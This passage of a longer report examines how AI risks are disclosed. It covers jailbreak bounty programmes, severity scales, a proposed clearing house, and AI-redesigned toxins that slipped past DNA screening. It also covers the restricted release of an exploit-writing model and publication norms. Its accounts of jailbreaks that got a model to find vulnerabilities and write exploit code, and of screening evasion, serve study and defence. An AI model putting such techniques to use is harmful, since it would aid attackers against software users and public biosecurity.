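If the report reaches the right team, the developer rates the flaw's severity, often by criteria the finder can't see. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to rate a successful attack low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, finds that developers listen but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for a fix. Finders are tempted to overstate severity, since a critical flaw earns them more money and attention than a minor one.

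The lack of an agreed measure caused disruption in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had induced the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off access for everyone.

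Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It trained the new filter anyway. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, although it says government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

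After the episode, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticise most of the industry's reporting channels, praise this one. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft, the total score on four criteria determines the level, from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

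| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be level 0, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. This limits how far a developer can understate a finding's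 severity, although the developer still chooses the four scores that produce the level.

The finding that took Fable 5 offline would rate very low by this standard, which is unsurprising because Anthropic wrote the standard after the event. The reasoning is still sound, since stopping one model from doing what several others do freely protects very few people. But the standard makes the rating of a flaw in one company's model depend on how careful its competitors are. If every leading chatbot gives out the same dangerous information, an assessor could conclude that no single one adds much risk.

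In *Jailbreak Evaluation*, Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and companies it affects. The researcher's jailbreak for four chatbots would therefore score higher than one that worked on a single model. Anthropic instead measures breadth by the number of kinds of attack, and none of its four criteria covers the number of companies affected.

The discoverability criterion gives a technique a score of 0 if a trusted finder keeps it confidential and the full score if it is already public. This describes the immediate risk accurately, but a finder who stays quiet may get a lower rating and a slower response than one who posts the jailbreak online. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and promises to start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks, but a finder who keeps a moderately rated one confidential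 has no such assurance.

In November 2026, Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Like the earlier scale, it considers capability gains, scope and ease of use. If developers adopt it, the researcher might at least get comparable answers from different companies.

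### Permission to publish

A researcher who finds a jailbreak could earn money by sending it to a bounty programme, but might then lose the right to write about it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that produces detailed answers about biological threats. Accepted applicants get free access to a model with Anthropic's latest safeguards and a set of harmful questions to try. In return, they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

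Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it. They may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may publish the data they submit. OpenAI's bounty agreement also covers all prompts, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

The risk that people will use AI to make weapons is a good reason for some of this secrecy. A reader could learn what to ask from the list of test questions. Publishing a working jailbreak before the fix would let anyone use it, and the company could not take back instructions somebody had already copied. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this argument, and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks.

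A jailbreak prompt that no longer works on one company's chatbot may still work on another's. That is a reason to keep the prompt secret even after the first company fixes the flaw, but it is also a strong reason to tell the other company, which the bounty agreements do not clearly allow. Our researcher could report the jailbreak to one developer, collect the reward, and then need permission to warn the other three.

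Anthropic has different rules for other kinds of flaw. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its websites and other online systems, asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each one. On HackerOne, Anthropic says that it fully supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation before they do.

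Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic is so much more open about hacking than about biology because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. The timing fits, since the open programme followed the government's intervention within weeks. But a company might also reasonably be more secretive about biology even without outside pressure, because a vendor can patch a software vulnerability that a jailbroken model finds, while nobody can patch the human body in the same way. That would justify withholding prompts and answers, but not preventing a finder from telling the government or another developer that a problem exists.

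Strict agreements may also drive away the people a bounty is meant to attract. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for its model GPT-5.5, users of Hacker News objected that the agreement would silence participants and leave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One said the subject interested them but that signing was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from forum comments how many capable people stay away. Still, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers already publish on X instead, which gives developers no time to respond before a flaw is public.

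They propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw. This seems to preserve nearly all the benefits of secrecy, and its main drawback for the company is embarrassment.

### An independent clearing house

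Even if companies made those changes, the researcher would still have to deal with four companies. For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, check who was sending them, and grade them by a common standard with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and give the developers limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a reward from a fund that the developers supported.

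Longpre and colleagues proposed a coordination centre for AI flaws in 2025. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre might direct reports to the right people. For example, Meta could subscribe to all reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, while a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

Parts of a system for reporting flaws already exist. FLARE-AI can send a report to CERT/CC, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about jailbreaks, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to reveal how much they share. Anthropic has promised to take part in a US government clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which President Trump's administration ordered in June 2026. But none of them handles the whole process of grading a jailbreak, arranging the fixes and agreeing a disclosure date with the finder.

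A clearing house would have its own problems. Unlike FLARE-AI, it would have to keep the reports it was working on, including some of the most dangerous jailbreaks. Sharing each report with several companies and governments would also risk a leak like the one in the PHP case. And if developers paid for the organisation, it might hesitate to criticise them.

The clearing house would also lack CERT/CC's main source of influence over slow vendors, the threat to publish. No responsible organisation would release a working weapons jailbreak because a company had missed a deadline, and the companies would know that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearing house publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. This might replace some of that influence, because customers and regulators could put pressure on the slowest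 companies without learning how any jailbreak worked. Attackers could use the same figures to choose which model to try first, so it might be wise to publish them a few months late.

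## How much detail should be released, and to whom?

Researchers can release different parts of a finding to different readers at different times. Most findings consist of a claim, summary results, a method, code and data, and some come with an AI model. Similarly, a clearing house could publish how many jailbreaks each model had while keeping the prompts secret.

| Part | What a critic can do with it | What an attacker gains |
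|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ask whether it is plausible | News that the attack is possible |
| Aggregate results | Check the arithmetic and compare other studies | A sense of which attacks are worth trying |
| Method | Look for mistakes in the design and try to repeat it | Instructions, for anyone skilled enough to follow them |
| Code | Rerun the test and look for bugs | A working tool |
| Data | Recalculate the results and inspect single cases | Sometimes a list of victims or ready-made designs |
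| Model | Try cases that the researchers did not choose | The capability itself |

The parts lower in the table aren't always more dangerous. In Li's re-identification study, releasing the scientists' names could have hurt people more than releasing the code, but a critic would have needed those names to check the six matches. Critics and attackers often want the same material, because both want to see whether the attack works. Withholding it therefore also gives readers less reason to believe the claim.

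### Proving possession with a hash

Someone who keeps a finding private may still want to prove later that they had it. Robert Hooke faced this problem in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram, and he revealed the solution two years later. The modern version uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint of fixed length. It works like this:

1. The finder describes the flaw in a file, *m*, which includes their name and the exploit.
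2. They generate a long random number, *r*, and keep it secret.
3. They compute *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and publish *c* somewhere that records the date and doesn't let them change it afterwards.
4. Once a fix is out, they publish *r* and *m*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the result is *c*.

Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its SHA-256 fingerprint or to make two files with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the file identified only which of a program's 50,000 functions contained the flaw, an attacker could compute all 50,000 possible fingerprints in under a second and look for the match.

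A match proves that the file existed by the date of the fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the exploit works, that the flaw is serious, or that the person who published the fingerprint found the flaw. A dishonest finder could also publish fingerprints of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct ones, so a reader should ask how many have not been revealed. The fingerprint also gives defenders no information they can act on.

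The method also depends on the security of the hash function. In 2007, the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a fingerprint that they presented as their prediction of the next American presidential election. They had exploited a known weakness in MD5, an older hash function, to prepare twelve documents that named different winners but had the same fingerprint. They explained the trick to warn people to stop using MD5.

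### Toxins that passed the screen

A laboratory that wants to make a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company, whose software compares each order with known toxins and pathogens. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether AI could get a toxin past that check. They used open-source design tools to change the amino acid sequence of ricin, a deadly poison, while trying to preserve the protein's shape. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

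Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, screened thousands of the variants. Up to 100% passed, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). Horvitz had written up the result for a workshop, where a White House biosecurity official held up the paper and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this," according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (The Tech, 2025).

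The researchers adopted the procedure of a computer emergency response team. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that they alerted government biosecurity experts and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA companies. They decided that anyone else with the tools and expertise to replicate the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told.

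Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, worked out why it had failed. The program looked for long stretches that matched a known toxin, and the AI tools had changed too much of the sequence to leave any. But the tools had preserved the parts that the toxin's structure depends on, so Beal's team could screen for those.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
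| October 2023 | Rewritten ricin passes the screening |
| Within about two weeks | Developers make a first fix |
| Around July 2024 | The team tells the consortium's members about the flaw and the updated software |
| December 2024 | The team posts a preprint with many details left out |
| October 2025 | *Science* publishes the full study |
| July 2026 | The team publishes tests of the updated software on DNA fragments |

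A fix that worked only for ricin would have been of limited use, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins, including 62 toxins and ten viral proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the researchers generated about 76,000 variants. The original programs flagged nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the variants, and some programs missed far more than others. After the update, the software flagged 97%, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

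That 97% probably covers only the variants most likely to work. Schneier on Security's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* (2025) describes a group of designs that were unlikely to fold into the right shape. The software generally did not flag them, which is reasonable if they are harmless. The article also says that developers had updated only three of the four programs. Nobody made any of the proteins, so the researchers used computer predictions to judge which ones might be toxic.

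An attacker might also order a gene in short pieces and join them later. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four screening programs would catch such pieces, using about 700,000 fragments cut from 5,505 dangerous sequences. Two of the programs worked well on fragments as short as 50 DNA letters, although the American government's framework currently calls for screening only down to 200. The third missed many dangerous fragments and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. Nearly all the sequences were rewritten ones that at least three of the four programs had already caught whole, so the result is weak evidence about the variants that had escaped before.

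The software still recognises dangerous sequences by their resemblance to known ones. One program caught almost no fragments that shared less than about 30% of their sequence with the original. Wittmann and colleagues think current AI tools largely can't design working proteins that differ this much, and cite a laboratory study with harmless proteins that supports this. If design tools improve enough, existing screening will stop working. Software that predicts what a protein does would be the obvious replacement, but none is ready for use.

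### Two weeks to patch, nearly two years to publish

In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann recalled that the first fix took a week or two and the first paper about a month. Deciding what the paper could say took another one and a half to nearly two years. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, some of whom wanted full disclosure and others very little published.

Omitting operational detail was the simplest option, but it nearly kept the study out of *Science*. The journal rejected the first submission because the description was too vague to reproduce, and reviewers asked for details the team had deliberately withheld. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from replicating the work.

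The solution was to hand the sensitive material to a third party, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS explained how the team sorted it by asking how much each item would help an attacker who already had the open-source tools:

- The rewritten protein sequences would save an attacker some work.
- The sequences together with a record of which ones the software flagged would save more.
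- The complete code would let an attacker produce new variants without having to assemble the tools.

The record of which designs the screening software flagged seems especially worth protecting. Without it, an attacker would have to obtain the software or place suspicious orders to learn which designs pass.

Researchers who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it. An expert committee reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the rules allow IBBIS to declassify material once the risk has passed, and that they set out how to choose a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this indefinitely. Few university researchers could afford to do so, so this arrangement will spread more easily if one organisation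 can look after many researchers' data.

Asking what each item added to the risk also let the team publish more. The 2025 paper includes a lot that the preprint left out, because the team concluded that much of it would not help an attacker who could already download the tools. Alexanian said that protein designers had found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings, many of which contained little data. The warning was meant to change these designers' behaviour, so the data had a practical use beyond satisfying reviewers.

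The delay did less harm than it might have, because the companies that needed the fix had it long before the public heard about the problem. Nearly two years of deliberation would have been much harder to defend if the fix had depended on people the team didn't know.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its fifty users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, got access under Project Glasswing. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before others had equally capable models. OpenAI had also held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, but it feared misuse that it had not yet seen, while Anthropic already had a list of real vulnerabilities.

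In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also reported testing the model on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Mythos wrote working exploits for them 181 times, while the company's previous best model had managed two in several hundred attempts.

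Most of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic described only a few in detail. One was a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that a researcher said had been there for 27 years. Willison looked up the project's list of fixes, found a matching patch from 25 March and confirmed that the surrounding code was about that old. He could check this because the code and the patch were public. Outsiders had no way to check the thousands of flaws that Anthropic had counted but not described.

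Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the update that reported the 10,000 serious flaws found by partners, also gave more detailed figures. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic had also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, with these results by 22 May:

| High- and critical-severity flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
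| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported some flaws to maintainers without checking them first, because some maintainers asked for the raw findings. Only 14% of the reported flaws had been patched. Many reports were less than 90 days old, and Anthropic thinks it missed some unannounced patches. But it also admits that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

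Anthropic released defensive tools before the model. Claude Security, which searches a company's code for flaws and proposes repairs, ran on the weaker Claude Opus 4.7. Business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers to fix it. Only qualifying customers' security teams were offered the more specialised tools that Anthropic's partners had used with Mythos Preview. This restriction makes sense because a tool that finds flaws in a company's own code can usually find them in someone else's.

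The restriction ended sooner than the April announcement suggested. In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. About a week later, it said it intended to release one "in the coming weeks", according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. On 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners, though the export controls soon interrupted access to both.

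### "A highlight reel"

Ten days after the announcement, the security researcher Bruce Schneier republished *Mythos and Cybersecurity* on his site, Schneier on Security. He had written the essay with David Lie for *The Globe and Mail*. They described Anthropic's decision as the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long asked for, but complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes".

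Above all, Schneier and Lie wanted to know how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms. Anthropic had said that security contractors agreed with its severity ratings in 89% of a sample of 198 cases. That figure doesn't measure how many of the reported flaws were real, and other researchers had found that similar models report plausible but nonexistent flaws in sound code. If an expert has to sort through thousands of false reports, a model is much less dangerous, and also less useful. The security company AISLE had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, so it was unclear how large an advance Mythos Preview was.

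The May figures partly address this. Of the 1,752 findings that people checked, 90.6% were real, which is a low rate of false alarms, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Firms working with Anthropic, or occasionally Anthropic itself, did the checking, and the company doesn't explain how it chose which findings to check first. The figures also don't cover the nearly 17,000 findings that the model had rated less serious. They made the claim more believable, but the checks were not the independent auditing that Schneier and Lie had asked for.

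Anthropic says it is withholding the details because publishing them before users have installed the patches would put those users at risk. That is a good reason to keep an exploit secret but a poor one to withhold a false-alarm rate, which would help an attacker very little and which Anthropic published six weeks later. The company could have given outsiders more information in April with almost no harm to security.

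Schneier and Lie also objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They accepted that the makers of widely used software were a sensible place to start, but they worried about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks, whose unusual software the model probably handled less well. An attacker who knew such a system could supply the missing expertise, while the engineers who defended it had no access to the model. They proposed giving academics and specialists in these fields funded access.

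One reader of the blog objected that wider access brings its own risk of abuse, for instance when professors share the model with their students. Another doubted that anybody needs Mythos Preview to find flaws in medical devices or industrial controls, because that software is already so insecure. If so, keeping the model from attackers does little to protect a hospital, but giving it to the hospital's suppliers could still help them fix the flaws faster. Willison, who was not given access either, thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

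### How long a head start is worth

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for letting defenders use a new AI model first. It models a company deciding how long to keep its new model from attackers while defenders use it. Defenders and attackers then race to find the same flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it.

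In each week, either side has some chance of completing its next step, and a better model raises that chance. If the chance is *κ*, the step takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, the researchers put the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 and of writing an exploit at 0.26, so an attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same calculation, with their figures for the other steps and for the older Claude Opus 4.6, gives these averages for a single flaw:

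| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch released |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only defenders | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing the model to everyone speeds up both sides but lengthens the attackers' lead, because they have fewer steps to complete. If only defenders have it, the patch comes before the attack. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers and gain very little when both sides improve together.

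The company also loses money each week it holds the model back. Under the researchers' assumptions, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. When they varied the estimated abilities at random, some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model being released.

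The general conclusion is more reliable than the 168-day figure, though it follows almost directly from the assumptions. Exclusive access to a better model can hardly hurt defenders, so only the penalty assigned to delay limits the head start. The researchers chose that penalty themselves because no public data exist. Five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly probabilities from published test results. The 168-day figure is also based on two flaws existing at once. With only one, the best head start is about half as long.

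A company can't promise a 168-day head start if a competitor is about to release something similar. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, ended Mythos Preview's advantage in writing browser exploits after about four months. Landolt and colleagues include only one AI company in their model and leave competition for future work. They also treat all defenders as a single player who gets access on the first day, so their model can't be used to decide which defenders should get access first, the question Schneier and Lie raise.

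### Does managed access favour the rich?

Managed access tends to favour large organisations, because they are easier to vet and more likely to know somebody at the company that controls access. IBBIS asks applicants for an affiliation with a recognisable institution or a good explanation of why they lack one. An independent researcher or somebody at a small institute abroad may find this harder to provide than a professor at a famous university would. IBBIS does give rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply.

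Nationality can also affect who gets access. Anthropic bars Chinese firms from its models, and in June, American export controls briefly required the company to exclude all foreign nationals. In May, Anthropic planned to choose further Glasswing partners with the US and allied governments, so a hospital supplier in a non-allied country had little reason to expect an invitation.

How much restricted access matters depends on whether people need access to be protected. In the toxin case, IBBIS restricts material that would mainly help an attacker or a researcher, while the improved screening works for everyone. The gene synthesis consortium has more than 40 members in ten countries, and a person living near one of their customers is safer even if they have never heard of IBBIS. With Mythos Preview, the restricted model was itself the defence. Repairs to Firefox or Linux also protected users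 in poor countries who installed them, but a medical device maker outside the programme could not use the model to find flaws in its own devices.

NTI's *AIxBio*, which describes a framework for managing access to biological AI tools, recommends balancing security against equitable access. Funding is one way to do this. For Glasswing, Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. But credits help only those who have access, and a small team also needs people to check and fix the flaws the model finds. For many organisations, a report that includes a tested patch would be more useful than access to the model.

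## Who sets and enforces the norms?

Microsoft's toxin researchers spent nearly two years asking other people what they could safely publish, but most researchers don't have to ask anyone. When several groups have the same finding, it becomes public as soon as the least worried group releases it.

### Ten careful groups

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why letting each group decide for itself whether to publish leads to too much publication, even if everyone means well. Suppose ten groups have discovered the same dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. With *N* groups that each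 have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value. Whether the groups' errors are independent matters a lot. Groups that read the same papers and consult the same experts tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that somebody publishes then falls towards 10%.

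The publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism is a close historical parallel to publishing research on AI risks. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether that was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

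The groups could remedy this by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but they may not know who the others are. A group that describes its finding to look for them may spread the finding by doing so.

A group can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone, by asking what it would conclude if it knew that it was the most optimistic of the ten. Experienced bidders similarly bid less than they think an object is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a simple case in which the true value of an action averages zero, and both that value and the error in each estimate have a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. Few real decisions come with numbers like these, but the threshold should still be higher when more people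 could act.

The last remedy is to defer to the group. In the ten-group example, a majority vote would go wrong only if at least six groups made the mistake, which would happen about once in 7,000 times. If the groups can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and publish only if it thinks most of the others would agree. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen group decide for all ten would reduce the risk from 65% to 10%.

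It is less clear who should vote. Those able to publish a re-identification technique are mostly computer scientists, but the technique exposes forum users and interviewees. Bostrom and colleagues mention that a vote might include everyone the decision affects, but leave the question open.

Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite failure. Suppose ten parties must all consent before a useful and fairly harmless paper can appear, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. A researcher who needs permission from every company affected by a jailbreak faces roughly this problem, as does the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

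Bostrom and colleagues also discuss a case that is awkward for their principle, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. The papers revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that more conformity could make a community that is already too deferential worse.

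*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that people wrongly apply it even to those who already allow for their own fallibility. Both points are useful against someone who cites the curse as if it settled whether to publish. The curse is a good reason to consult other people before publishing, but it isn't evidence that a particular finding is dangerous.

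### What conferences ask

Biologists have tried to solve this problem through their journals. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for potential misuse and seek outside advice on the worrying ones. In AI, the most prestigious places to publish are conferences, so they have the power closest to that of the journals in biology.

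In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, good and bad. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) recommended that every conference do the same, but warned that the statements would be counterproductive if they became an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It wanted researchers to consider the impact before starting a project.

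The following year, *Partnership on AI's Managing the Risks of AI Research* made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Disclose more information in papers; make it normal to discuss the consequences of research |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier; commend people who identify harmful ones |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors engage with consequences; set up a separate review for risky papers |

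These proposals are sensible and rather mild. They would produce more discussion of risk, but they don't cover what should happen when people conclude that a paper is dangerous.

The Partnership on AI is more candid about the difficulties on its project page. Someone who finds a way to make realistic fake video could tell people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to be building one, and checking such claims takes work and invites accusations of gatekeeping. The Partnership suggests having a pool of outside experts advise on hard cases under confidentiality agreements. It also suggests that authors could discuss the risks privately with reviewers, to avoid giving readers ideas for misuse.

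The rules that conferences have since adopted vary, even from year to year at the same conference. USENIX Security is one of the four leading computer security conferences.

| Conference | Statement on ethics | Rule on vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist, with no separate impact section required | Follow the disclosure procedure of the system's owner |
| USENIX Security 2026 | A compulsory appendix | Tell those responsible as soon as possible, or justify waiting |
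| USENIX Security 2027 | An appendix "strongly encouraged" | Consult the 2026 guidelines |

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, doesn't count impact statements toward its 2026 page limit, so authors don't have to cut results to make room for one.

The rule in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook lets the system's owner set the timetable. That works well if the owner has a reasonable procedure, but some companies ask anyone who finds a flaw to wait for written permission to publish. A researcher who followed that procedure might never publish, whereas CERT/CC would publish an ordinary software flaw after 45 days. The rule also gives no guidance on threats that have no owner.

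For its 2026 conference, USENIX required authors to say whom they had told about a vulnerability and what happened next. Authors who had told nobody before submitting had to argue convincingly that the delay was in the interest of users or the public, or risk rejection. Its guidelines suggest reporting widespread flaws through a coordinating organisation. They state that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish, or not to do the research at all.

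Authors could withhold code until defenders had put protections in place, and could ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opened. First-round papers, due in final form in mid-January, could be delayed by up to seven months. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to show reviewers material in confidence where possible, even if they will never release it. A similar arrangement might have spared the toxin researchers some of their trouble with *Science*.

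But conferences have much less control over information than over prestige. Both NeurIPS and USENIX let authors put a paper online while reviewers are still reading it. If the reviewers then decide it is too dangerous to publish, attackers may have had it for months.

NeurIPS also separates ethical advice from the power to reject papers. Reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who only comment on it. In extreme cases, the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS (2026) asked its volunteer ethics reviewers to review up to five papers each in July and August, long after the experiments were finished.

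### Do the rules change what researchers do?

The best evidence comes from security conferences. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences, searched their published papers for terms related to ethics, and interviewed 20 researchers. These terms were largely absent into the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3% of papers in 2024. The increase came before any of the four conferences required every paper to discuss ethics, and some of it may reflect more research on human subjects.

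USENIX introduced the requirement in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that over 20% of papers were rejected in the first round, mainly because authors had left the section out. Conferences like this reject most papers anyway, so the figure presumably covers only those rejected before a full review. A conference can therefore make authors write something, but enforcing the requirement this way means rejecting a lot of research over a missing section.

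More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. Two junior researchers admitted copying wording from other papers or having a language model write it. One former programme chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". By the 2027 conference, USENIX had made its ethics appendix optional again, but it can still reject papers on ethical grounds.

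The sample was small and probably included people with an unusual interest in ethics. There is decent evidence that the rules change what authors write about ethics, but none that they lead authors to notify vendors sooner or withhold more dangerous details, which Hantke and colleagues didn't measure.

The interviews suggest two reasons a stricter rule might not help much. One participant had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. This is the unilateralist's curse among conferences, since an author needs only one of them to accept the paper. Interviewees liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four but doubted that anyone could staff it. Two senior researchers recalled a service that let authors ask about ethics in advance. It closed because few people used it, and the authors who most needed advice were perhaps the least likely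 to think to ask.

One junior researcher opposed ever rejecting such papers, because the author would then have to find a mitigation alone, without "a lot of brains working together". Most of the others disagreed when the research itself had been unethical. The argument is stronger for a properly conducted study with a dangerous result, but it depends on other researchers working on the problem.

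### When the employer decides

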